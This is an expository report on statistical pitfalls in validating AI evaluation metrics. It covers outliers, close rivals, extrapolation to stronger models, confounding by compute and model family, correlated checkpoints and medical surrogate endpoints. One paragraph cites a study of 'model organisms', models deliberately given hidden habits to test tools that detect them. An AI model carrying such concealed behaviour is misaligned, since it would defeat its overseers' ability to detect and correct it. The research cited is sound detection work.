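A single extreme model can produce a high correlation even when the metric and target are uncorrelated across the other models. Suppose nine models have zero correlation, and both scores are standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across these nine (dividing by nine). A tenth model, perhaps from a failed training run, scores −5 on both. The mean of all ten is then −0.5 on each axis. The sum of squared deviations on each axis is 9 + 25 − 2.5 = 31.5, and the sum of products of deviations is 0 + 25 − 2.5 = 22.5. So r is 22.5/31.5, or 0.71, with a p-value of about 0.02.

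Measures based on order are less sensitive. If the nine models also have no rank correlation, Spearman's ρ for all ten is 0.27. Pairwise accuracy is 60%, because the metric correctly orders 18 of the 36 pairs among the nine and all nine pairs that include the tenth.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for such outliers in the 2019 WMT metrics competition. It covered 18 language pairs, typically with 10 to 15 translation systems each, and most systems had 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings. The usual way to find outliers is to count standard deviations from the mean, but an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which helps to hide it. Mathur and colleagues used the median instead:

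1. Find the median human score.
2. Find each system's distance from that median, take the median of those distances, and multiply it by 1.483. The result is called the MAD.
3. Remove any system whose human score is more than 2.5 MADs from the median.

In the invented table, the median human rating is 5.75 and the median distance from it is 0.75, so the MAD is 1.11. Chatbot F, rated 9.0, is 2.9 MADs away and counts as an outlier. By the usual method, it is 1.8 standard deviations from the mean and would not count as one.

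Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained at least one outlier. The table gives three metrics' Pearson correlations with human ratings, before and after removing the outliers. YiSi-1 compares the meaning of a translation with that of a human reference, while YiSi-2 uses the original sentence instead of a reference.

| Language pair | Systems kept | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Kazakh | 9 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
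| English–German | 20 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Russian | 11 of 12 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Lithuanian–English | 10 of 11 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| Gujarati–English | 10 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

The result for YiSi-2 on English–German resembles the invented case of ten models. Its correlation of 0.92 came almost entirely from two systems, and across the other 20 it was zero. Including those two systems also made BLEU look nearly as good as YiSi-1 (0.97 against 0.99), when it was clearly behind without them (0.81 against 0.92).

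Removing the two extreme systems lowers BLEU's correlation on English–Kazakh from 0.85 to 0.58. Some fall is expected even if BLEU is equally accurate everywhere, because removing those systems narrows the range of quality. With nine systems left, Fisher's confidence interval around 0.58 runs from −0.14 to 0.90, which includes the original 0.85. The fall shows how much the published figure depended on those two systems, but it doesn't establish that BLEU's true correlation on ordinary systems is 0.58.

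Outliers are real systems and may be the best evidence of a metric's faults, which is a serious objection to deleting them. On Gujarati–English, most metrics had scored the outlier too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation to 0.97 by discarding BLEU's worst mistake. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a very poor system, and anyone who planned to use it to catch bad translations would want to know that. Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers only in the human scores, because a system with an unusual combination of human and metric scores may be one the metric got wrong. They also caution against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers, although their closing recommendations tell researchers to remove outliers before computing Pearson's r.

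In the study of professional benchmarks, Zhu instead kept every weak model and transformed the scores to deal with the long lower tail. That is reasonable when the question is how abilities vary across all models. For a validation claim, it is best to report the correlation with and without the weak models, plot every model, and state how the metric scored each one removed.

Adding two or three entries to a comparison can change the result substantially, as a study of grammar correction shows. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) collected human judgements of corrected student essays. The base set contained corrections from 11 neural systems and one human editor who made only minimal changes. The study then added the uncorrected essays, a fluent human rewrite and the output of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Two of the metrics,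 M² and ERRANT, compare individual edits with those in a reference correction. GLEU counts matching word sequences, and SOME is a language model fine-tuned on human ratings.

| Set compared | M² | ERRANT | GLEU | SOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Plus uncorrected essays | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Plus fluent rewrite and GPT-3.5 | −0.24 | −0.50 | −0.04 | 0.93 |
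| Plus all three | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The uncorrected essays raise every correlation because human raters ranked them last, and metrics that reward edits give the lowest score to a text with none. The fluent rewrite and GPT-3.5 have the opposite effect. Raters ranked them first and second, but their extensive rewording matches few of the reference edits, so M² and ERRANT scored them low. Adding 14 reference corrections raised M²'s correlation only from −0.24 to −0.15. A paper could honestly report a correlation of 0.93 or −0.24 for M², depending on which of these three texts it included.

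Kobayashi and colleagues also compared their base set with 12 older systems, built before neural networks became dominant in the field. When raters judged whole sentences, nine of the 11 metrics had a lower correlation on the newer set. ERRANT's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.56, while GLEU's rose from 0.65 to 0.85. With only 12 systems in each set, a change of this size in one metric is weak evidence. Drops in nine of 11 metrics are more suggestive, but all the metrics were tested on the same systems, so chance could have lowered several correlations together.

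### Close rivals

Deutsch and colleagues measured how well ROUGE's ranking of summarisation systems agrees with human judgements. Across all pairs of systems, Kendall's τ was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs up to half a ROUGE point apart, it was 0.08 and zero. The systems in REALSumm fall into groups about five ROUGE points apart, and most of ROUGE's apparent success there came from distinguishing between these groups.

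About a fifth of SummEval's 120 possible pairs, or 24, are within half a point, and a τ of 0.08 corresponds to ranking 13 of them correctly. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for ROUGE's accuracy would run from about 34% to 74%. Noise in the human ratings, which matters most for close pairs, adds to the uncertainty. The result therefore shows only that the correlations of 0.45 and 0.73 were no evidence that ROUGE could detect small differences, not that ROUGE is useless for them. Deutsch and colleagues add that a weak metric can still guide a field over the long run, because many small gains, some of them illusory, may add up to a large, real one.

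Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU differences with human judgments for all 1,362 pairs of WMT systems. When the BLEU difference was statistically significant but below three points, human raters saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Published improvements were typically one or two points. For significant BLEU differences of three to five points, human raters still saw no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. When the BLEU difference was not significant, human raters significantly preferred one of the systems in about half of the pairs. Newer metrics such as YiSi-1 made fewer errors, but all five metrics shared more than half of each metric's errors, so agreement among metrics is weak evidence that they are right.

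The pattern holds when language models do the judging. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) examines search systems entered in a 2024 competition at TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations. A language model's judgements of the retrieved documents ranked the systems much as human assessors did (τ = 0.89). Among the top 20 systems, though, τ was 0.51, which means about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. The language model's top system came fifth in the human ranking, and the human assessors' top system came sixth in the language model's ranking. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) tested automatic rankings of chat models against Chatbot Arena and found lower agreement in every setting when the models had similar Arena ratings.

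Deutsch and colleagues defined "close" pairs as models with similar metric scores, which shows how far to trust a small gain in the metric. Defining them by similar human ratings instead shows whether the metric can detect small differences in quality, but a metric will perform poorly on such pairs if the ratings are too noisy to show reliably which model is better.

Another common test sorts systems by human rating and calculates a metric's correlation with those ratings for systems 1 to 4, then 2 to 5, and so on. Using windows of a constant size like these, Mathur and colleagues found no consistent trend with quality. On German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two windows shared three systems. WMT's organisers had instead gradually narrowed the comparison to the best four systems. Correlations fell towards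 zero or below for seven of the 18 language pairs, and the organisers took this as a sign that metrics fail on high-quality translations.

Chance would produce such swings. With four systems, Fisher's standard error is 1/√(4 − 3), or 1. If the true correlation within a window were 0.57, as in the range-restriction example, the observed correlation would typically fall between −0.87 and 0.99. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that correlations for most grammar metrics swung between positive and negative in windows of four but were fairly stable in windows of eight. The swings alone cannot support their conclusion that most metrics lack the precision to separate top systems. Better evidence is that correlations for the metric SOME stayed relatively stable in the same windows, with the same small samples and the same noise in the human ratings.

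### Models stronger than any in the validation set

A metric is often applied next to a model better than any used to validate it. The correction for range restriction does not cover this case, because it assumes that the same linear relationship holds for better models, and nobody has data on whether it does.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this directly in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They evaluated 11 methods that estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 questions, using other models' complete results to learn how those answers relate to the full score. The metric is the set of 50 answers and the target is the full score, which is known exactly, so noisy human ratings cannot explain a failure. The tests covered 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each.

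In one test, the predictor was fitted on a random 75% of the models and tested on the rest. In the other, it was fitted on the weakest half and tested on the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Random split | Weak models to strong |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

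On the random split, regression was much more accurate than the plain average. On stronger models, its error was almost three times that of the plain average, which doesn't use other models and so has nothing to extrapolate. Adding questions hardly helped the regression. With 200 questions, its error fell only to 11.1 points, while the plain average's fell to 2.0.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts with the new model's average on the sampled questions and uses the older models only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a new model gets 70% on a sample of 50 questions out of 1,000. A regression on the older models' results predicts 72% on those 50 and 66% on the other 950. The sample therefore looks six points easier than the rest, which make up 95%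 of the questions, so the estimate is 70 − 0.95 × 6, or 64.3%. If the regression underestimates the new model by ten points on every question, the six-point difference stays the same and the error cancels, which doesn't happen when regression is used alone.

The errors also grew as the new models became less similar to the old ones. Similarity was measured by whether new and old models got the same questions right and wrong more often than expected by chance. This pattern held for nearly every method, but not for the plain average. A validation set may therefore fail to cover a new model because the model is different, even if it is no stronger.

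These are errors in predicted scores, not in rankings. A regression that underestimated every strong model by 13 points would still rank them correctly, so the result matters more to teams that need to know a model's score than to teams that only need to know which of two models is better.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports a more encouraging result. It predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models using only data from before each release and five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, barely worse than the 4.6 points for scores hidden at random. But new releases are not necessarily stronger than all earlier models, and many resemble them. Five complete benchmark scores also provide far more information than 50 questions. The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are, and these are most likely for the unusual models that people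 most want to evaluate. The two studies are compatible if prediction works for models similar to earlier ones but fails for models that are much more capable.

### Matching the models to the decision

A team that wants to screen out weak models should validate its metric on models of widely varying quality, including bad ones, and keep the outliers. The number of bad models that pass matters more here than the correlation. YiSi-2 gave a very poor English–Russian system a high score, which would disqualify the metric for this purpose however well it correlated on the other systems. The bad models should also fail in different ways. Dai and colleagues suggest testing summarisation metrics on deliberately corrupted human-written summaries, which lets researchers control the type of error.

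Choosing between the two best candidates requires evidence from pairs of models about as close in quality as those two, which is expensive to collect. A study needs more than 90 independent pairs for the 95% interval around an accuracy of 60% to exclude 50%. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, but these are far from independent because each model appears in 13 of them. The human ratings must also be precise enough to order each pair. Deutsch and colleagues recommend spending the rating budget on direct comparisons between similar systems instead of separate ratings of very different ones. A team that cannot afford this validation may do better to skip the metric and spend the money on human ratings of its two candidates.

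For ranking future models, the most informative test holds out the strongest or newest models and tunes the metric only on the others, as Zhang and colleagues did. Any team with an existing set of models can do this without training more, although splitting a small set leaves few models in each group. A standard set of comparison models helps readers compare published correlations, and Perlitz and colleagues' software BenchBench makes such a set easier to use. However, no single set suits every purpose, whether screening models, choosing between close ones or ranking a new generation.

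## Model size and model family as hidden causes

Suppose the team's six chatbots also differ in size, with A the smallest and F the largest. Bigger models generally write better answers, so raters prefer them, and they also score higher on almost any automatic test. The automatic grades and the human ratings could then correlate at 0.92 even if the grader rewarded something raters never notice, such as rare vocabulary. A factor that affects both the metric and the target is called a confounder. Among language models, the likely confounder is usually training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's parameters (its adjustable weights) multiplied by its training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from).

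If a confounder is the only link between a metric and its target, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between metric and target is the product of their correlations with the confounder. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that the logarithm of model size accounted for 81% of the variance in models' stored factual knowledge and about half of the variance in their linguistic competence, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. Size alone would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.64 between the two abilities, which would be statistically significant with 20 models.

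Benchmarks for different skills often correlate strongly. The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in its public database and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A new coding benchmark that correlates at 0.7 with an established one therefore tracks it about as strongly as a typical mathematics benchmark would. Epoch warns that these correlations depend heavily on the range of models included, because capabilities rise with compute and release date. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

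In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the scores of 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each is supposed to measure. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also reported strong links between safety benchmarks and general capability in *Safetywashing* (2024).

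The result for reasoning and knowledge could mean that the benchmarks measure the same ability, or that they measure two abilities that both grow with scale. Desai and colleagues cannot tell which, because they did not remove the effect of general ability, and they list this as a limitation. They obtained similar results for models released before and after October 2024, but each group still contains models of very different sizes.

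### Partial correlation

The standard way to remove a confounder's effect is the partial correlation. A researcher fits a straight line that predicts the metric from log compute, fits another that predicts the target from log compute, and correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. With x for the metric, y for the target and z for log compute, the result is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

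If the metric and the target have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with log compute, then their partial correlation controlling for log compute is (0.8 − 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²), or about −0.05. Among models trained with the same compute, the metric would be almost useless for predicting the target.

Small changes in the inputs can change the partial correlation a lot, because the formula divides by a small number. If the original correlation were 0.85 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.21, and at 0.90 it would be 0.47. Sampling error is also large. Fisher's method applies with n − 4 in place of n − 3, so with 20 models the 95% interval around −0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.4. A partial correlation near zero over 20 models is a reason to doubt that the metric has any predictive value beyond that of compute, but it isn't proof.

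### Pooled and within-family results

Models can share a family as well as a size. A model family is a group of models with a common developer, base model, training data or recipe, and families differ in many ways at once. In the following invented example, each family has three models, and later families were trained with more compute.

| Family | Metric | Human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
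| X | 40, 42, 44 | 4.5, 3.5, 4.0 | −0.50 |
| Y | 50, 52, 54 | 6.5, 5.5, 6.0 | −0.50 |
| Z | 60, 62, 64 | 8.5, 7.5, 8.0 | −0.50 |
| All nine models | | | 0.93 |

The correlation is 0.93 when all the models are pooled but negative within every family. The metric correctly orders all 27 pairs of models from different families but only three of the nine pairs from the same family. A customer could use it to choose between developers, but a developer choosing between versions of its own model would be right more often if it picked the version with the lower score.

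Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found an example in a competition to predict how accurately image-recognition networks would classify new images. They grouped 54 networks by number of layers, so that networks within a group differed only in training settings such as batch size. One of their metrics, alpha, describes the shape of the distribution of eigenvalues calculated from a network's weights, and lower values are supposed to indicate a better network. Alpha fell as accuracy rose within each group, but rose with accuracy across all 54 networks. A second metric, based on the size of the largest eigenvalues, showed the opposite trends.

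Some of the trends within groups were weak, and the contest's other collection, which had 96 networks, showed no reversal. But anyone who used the pooled trend for the 54 networks to choose training settings would have changed those settings in the wrong direction.

A more recent case shows why adjusting for size may not be enough. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested four metrics of how similarly a language model represents different languages. It tested them as predictors of cross-lingual transfer, meaning how well a model performs in other languages after fine-tuning on English examples. The study covered 21 models from five families.

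The first check was a partial rank correlation that adjusted for the logarithm of the number of parameters. The second was a permutation test that shuffled the transfer scores 10,000 times within each model family. This shuffling preserves differences between families, so a metric gets a low p-value only if it also orders models correctly within families.

| Metric | Pooled correlation | Adjusted for parameters | p-value, shuffled within families |
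|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Adjusting for size did not change the result for ANC, which checks whether individual neurons respond similarly to a sentence and its translation. However, the shuffling test gave no clear evidence that ANC predicts quality within model families. ILO, which counts how often a word's nearest neighbours in the model's internal space come from other languages, passed both checks.

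Parameter count was a poor proxy for the differences between these families. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, while the largest OPT model has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 180 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, SmolLM3 used about 28 times as much compute. It was also trained on far more non-English text, and its transfer score was 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the OPT model. When Holmström and colleagues left out the OPT family, ANC's correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.64 and ILO's from 0.90 to 0.78.

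The evidence for ILO within families is weaker than it looks in the table. ILO's p-value comes from a one-sided test and is the lowest of four, and multiplying it by four to correct for the multiple tests gives 0.056. ANC's p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that ANC fails within families, since each family has few models and SmolLM3 has only one. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that their effective sample size for comparisons between families is closer to five than to 21.

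Comparing models within a family removes differences in data and training recipe, but usually not in size, because many families consist of models of different sizes. Shin and Lee (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection*, studied systems that detect faulty machines by their noise. Recordings of faults are rare, so developers train the network on a substitute task that needs only normal sounds and hope that networks that do well on it also detect faults well. Shin and Lee tested seven groups of five to nine models, most of which varied mainly in capacity. They caution that a difference in capacity can change both the substitute-task score and the fault-detection score without showing that one predicts the other.

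One example is Shin and Lee's group of five networks with 18 to 152 layers, trained by a method called SimSiam. The metric was uniformity, which measures how evenly a network spreads its representations of different sounds. Uniformity got worse with each increase in depth, and fault detection also tended to get worse, giving a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two. Counting layers would have predicted fault detection just as well, because it puts the networks in the same order as uniformity does. Shin and Lee also trained five SimSiam networks of another design, and the scores they report for these give a correlation of −0.70.

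Neither figure is reliable with five networks. Shin and Lee ran 21 such tests, and no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Even a correlation of 1.00 over five networks was not significant, because a random order of five items has a 2 in 120 chance (about 0.017) of exactly matching or reversing a given order.

### Whether to adjust for capability

Researchers disagree about how much an adjusted correlation can settle. One objection is that adjustment usually removes too little. Suppose that the metric and the target each have a correlation of 0.9 with a model's true capability and no other link, so their correlation is 0.81. Nobody can observe true capability, so the researcher adjusts for the number of parameters, which has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Parameters then have a correlation of 0.81 with the metric and with the target, and the partial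 correlation is

(0.81 − 0.81²) / (1 − 0.81²) = 0.154/0.344 = 0.45

The correct answer is zero. With 40 models, a correlation of 0.45 would be statistically significant, and a paper could report that the metric predicts the target "beyond model size". That claim would be literally true, because the metric contains information about data quality and training length that the parameter count lacks. But the metric would still not detect anything specific to the target.

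Adjusting for compute can also remove too much. Compute improves a model's answers by making the model more capable, and capability is a large part of what human raters reward. If a metric measures capability accurately, removing capability from both the metric and the ratings discards the signal the metric is meant to capture, and what remains may be mostly noise. Similarly, thermometer readings would look useless for predicting ice-cream sales if a researcher first adjusted both for temperature.

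Adjusting for a capability index can even create a correlation between the metric and the target. Many capability indices are averages of benchmark scores, which may include the metric or the target. If the index is the average of only those two, on a common scale, the target is always as far below the index as the metric is above it, so their partial correlation is exactly −1. With k benchmarks that all correlate equally with one another, adjusting for their average gives each pair a partial correlation of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three benchmarks and about −0.07 for 15.

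A study can easily use the same data to measure both capability and the outcome being compared with it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studies which pairs of models tend to fail together. It adjusts for the models' capability, but it estimates capability from the same table of right and wrong answers that it uses to measure shared failures. Epoch also includes each benchmark in its index of general capability before correlating the index with that benchmark, which is partly why the median correlation is as high as 0.90.

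Both objections are sound, but they apply to different claims. If a paper claims that its metric detects a particular quality, such as honesty or skill at sarcasm, a correlation that disappears after adjustment for capability undermines that claim. If it claims only that the metric ranks models by overall quality, the raw correlation is the relevant one. A good paper reports both correlations and its measure of capability.

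### What a confounded metric has to beat

If a metric is used only to rank models, it does not matter why it works, just as a barometer can help predict rain without causing it. But if the metric works because it tracks training compute, compute itself could be used to rank the models without running the evaluation.

In the example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.9, log compute predicts the target better than the metric does. If the scores are normally distributed, ranking models by compute puts about 86% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 80% when ranking by the metric. Adding the metric to a prediction from compute raises the explained variance from 81% to only 81.05%. Among models with equal compute, the metric orders about 48% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance.

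The metric would still be useful to someone who doesn't know a model's training compute, which developers of commercial models often keep secret. But it would not help a developer compare two recipes with the same training budget, where developers most want a metric that takes little compute.

So a validation claim should include log compute as a rival predictor. Ideally the metric predicts the target better than compute does, but a weaker metric may still be useful if the two together predict better than compute alone. If the metric's correlation with the target in the example were 0.88, it would still be lower than compute's, but adding the metric would raise the explained variance from 81% to 83.6%. Gevers and Daelemans ran this kind of test on commonsense benchmarks, with model size among the rival predictors. The check takes almost no extra work when the models' sizes and token counts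 are public.

### Related models as repeated evidence

Family membership causes a second problem, even when no confounder biases the correlation. Suppose a team has five versions of one base model. If the metric overrates the base model, it will probably overrate all five. The five versions then provide little more information than one observation, but Fisher's formula counts them as five independent observations.

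The size of the effect depends on two quantities. Let ρx be the correlation between the metric scores of two models from the same family, compared with the spread across the whole collection, and let ρy be the same for the target. If ρx is 0.8, then 80% of the metric's variance lies between families and 20% within them. When the metric and the target have no true association, the variance of r over N independent models is about 1/N. Each related pair adds a contribution proportional to ρxρy, and a model in a family of m has m − 1 relatives. The variance therefore grows by a factor of about

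1 + (m − 1)ρxρy

Dividing the number of models by this factor gives the effective number of models, which is the number of independent models that would give the same amount of information. With 20 models in four families of five, and with ρx and ρy both 0.8, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.56, so the effective number of models is about 5.6.

A team that treats 20 models from four families as independent will call any correlation beyond 0.44 significant. With this much similarity within families, a metric unrelated to the target will pass that threshold about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The appropriate threshold is about 0.84. Adding more models from the same families barely helps, because 200 models in four families of 50 are equivalent to only 6.2 independent models, and four families can never be equivalent to more than 6.25. Adding a fifth family would help more than adding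 180 models to the existing four.

This happens only when both scores are similar within families. If ρy is zero, the factor is 1 and each model counts as a full observation, however similar the metric scores are. Economists know the factor from studies of pupils in the same school or workers in the same firm. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, trace it to a 1986 paper by Moulton and point out that ignoring it is most harmful when groups are large.

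*When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) gives an example with 400 observations in 40 groups of ten, where the errors of two members of a group had a correlation of 0.77. For a predictor that was identical for all members of a group, the true variance was 7.94 times what the standard formula gives, so the 400 observations were worth about 50 independent ones. For a predictor that varied only within groups, the true variance was 0.23 times the standard figure, because comparing members of the same group cancels the errors they share. For the same reason, comparing models from the same family can be more precise than comparing the same number of unrelated models.

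Research on AI safety often uses collections of closely related models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studies models that researchers deliberately gave a hidden habit in order to test tools for finding such habits. In one collection, a tool called the logit lens tended to expose the habit more clearly in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). All 19 models in the collection were fine-tuned from one base model, with three habits and up to seven training recipes per habit. The effective sample size depends on how much of the variation comes from the habit and the recipe, and it is probably well below 19. Because the models share a base model, no analysis of them can show whether the correlation holds for other base models.

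*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measures how closely two models' scores would rise and fall together if the benchmarks had drawn different questions. For 12 model families on a public leaderboard, the median correlation was 0.71 between models of the same family and 0.50 between models from different providers. A broader survey of 45 families on one benchmark gave a median of 0.75.

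These figures describe errors that come from the choice of questions, so they cannot be used as ρx and ρy, which measure how similar the models' scores are within a larger collection. But they confirm that siblings are far from independent and show how much measured similarity depends on the method. In one family of five fine-tuned models, the median correlation was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects of the largest benchmark. Yang and Chen also consider a separate problem, in which a developer tests many variants and publishes the best. They calculate that 27 related variants count as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the similarity assumed.

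### Resampling by family and leaving a family out

A researcher can account for families without estimating ρx and ρy. The usual method is to bootstrap by family, which means drawing whole families of models at random, with repeats allowed. The resulting interval reflects how much the correlation would vary with other families. Desai and colleagues calculated their intervals this way. In the test where BBQ came out closer to reasoning than to bias, the difference between the two average correlations was 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

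They had 31 families. But with only four, a resample contains on average just 2.7 different families, and the bootstrap is no more reliable than it was for eight models. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that all methods of this type can give badly wrong intervals in small samples, and that the researcher has to know the boundaries between groups. For AI models these are often unclear, because a developer may fine-tune one company's base model on text generated by another company's model.

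Leaving out one family at a time is simpler and works with any number of families. The researcher recalculates the correlation without each family in turn and reports the full range of results. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the correlation fell markedly without three related models. In Holmström and colleagues' study, the correlations for both leading metrics fell markedly without the OPT family. Gevers and Daelemans used a stricter version, which fits the prediction on all families but one and tests it on the one left out. This comes closest to what a team with a new kind of model faces.

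### Checkpoints of one training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoints are an easy source of data points, but they are more closely related than any other models. Most things researchers measure during training also move in one direction. If two scores rise at every checkpoint, their rank correlation is exactly 1, even if they measure unrelated things. For example, an arithmetic score that rises at every checkpoint has a perfect rank correlation with the number of days since training began.

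Unrelated scores can be correlated even when they have no steady trend. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" between unrelated series. The simplest case is a pair of random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step. A walk that has risen tends to stay high for a long time, so two unrelated walks often spend long periods rising together or moving apart.

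*Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that rank correlations can also be large between unrelated series, even though they ignore the size of the movements. As two independent walks get longer, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation between them approaches 0.47 rather than zero, compared with 0.49 for Pearson's correlation and 0.33 for Kendall's. A Spearman correlation of 0.5 between two such walks is therefore unremarkable, however many points there are. With 2,000 points, any value beyond 0.044 is significant under the standard test. The probability of a false alarm approaches 100% as the series grow, and shuffling or bootstrapping the individual points doesn't fix this, because both methods treat the points as independent.

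For series that fluctuate around a fixed level, there is a correction much like the one for families. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes it. Let aₖ be the correlation between a metric score and the score k checkpoints later, and let bₖ be the same for the target. If the two series are unrelated, the variance of r is about

(1/n)(1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)aₖbₖ)

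where the sum runs over all gaps k from 1 to n − 1. The products aₖbₖ do the work that ρxρy did for families. Suppose there are 50 checkpoints and both series have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 at a distance of two, and so on. The variance is then 0.173 instead of 0.02, and the 50 checkpoints count as about seven independent points. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans, where, as Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) show in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, it also stops Fisher's transformation from working as intended.

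The correction does not apply to a learning curve, which has no fixed level, until the researcher removes the trend. One way is to correlate the change in the metric between consecutive checkpoints with the change in the target. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses another method to test whether fine-tuning checkpoints that do well on one unfamiliar dataset also do well on another. Both scores improve as the model learns its main task, so the study predicts each score from main-task performance and correlates the residuals. Neighbouring checkpoints can still have similar residuals, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent checkpoints.

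Whichever method a researcher uses, checkpoints from one run can show that a metric tracks progress in that run, which is useful for deciding when to stop training. They are not evidence about other models. For claims about other models, ten runs with five checkpoints each are much more informative than one run with 50.

### The medical lesson on surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Waiting for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The surrogate corresponds to the metric in this report, and survival corresponds to the target.

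The best-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Within about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients, but suppressing them with these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

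*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) had required a valid surrogate to predict the outcome and to capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Under the second requirement, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning whether the patient received the treatment should not change the forecast. The heart drugs failed this requirement because, of two patients with equally few extra heartbeats, the one taking the drug was in more danger.

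A correlation across existing models is evidence only that the metric predicts the target. Prentice's second requirement concerns what happens when someone changes a model. Suppose the chatbot team trains a model to write longer answers, which the automatic grader favours but human raters don't. The model's grade rises, but its human ratings stay the same. Two chatbots with a grade of 61 would now need different forecasts, depending on whether the team had trained them for length. The original correlation of 0.92 doesn't reflect this, because none of the six chatbots had been trained for length.

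Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, reviewed failures across several areas of medicine and concluded that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being a valid surrogate for it. They describe several ways a surrogate can fail, and each has a counterpart for models. The metric may measure a by-product of quality that doesn't affect quality itself, such as rare vocabulary. A training change may improve only the aspect of quality that the metric detects. It may do harm in a way that the metric doesn't detect, as the heart drugs did. Or it may improve the target without moving the metric, so a team that relies on the metric will discard a good idea.

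Prentice's requirement is strict and hard to confirm. Showing that a treatment has no remaining effect means accepting a null result, and a small study may miss a remaining effect because it lacks power. Medical statisticians have therefore turned to evidence from many trials. They treat each trial as one data point, pairing the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the true outcome, and check whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the true outcome.

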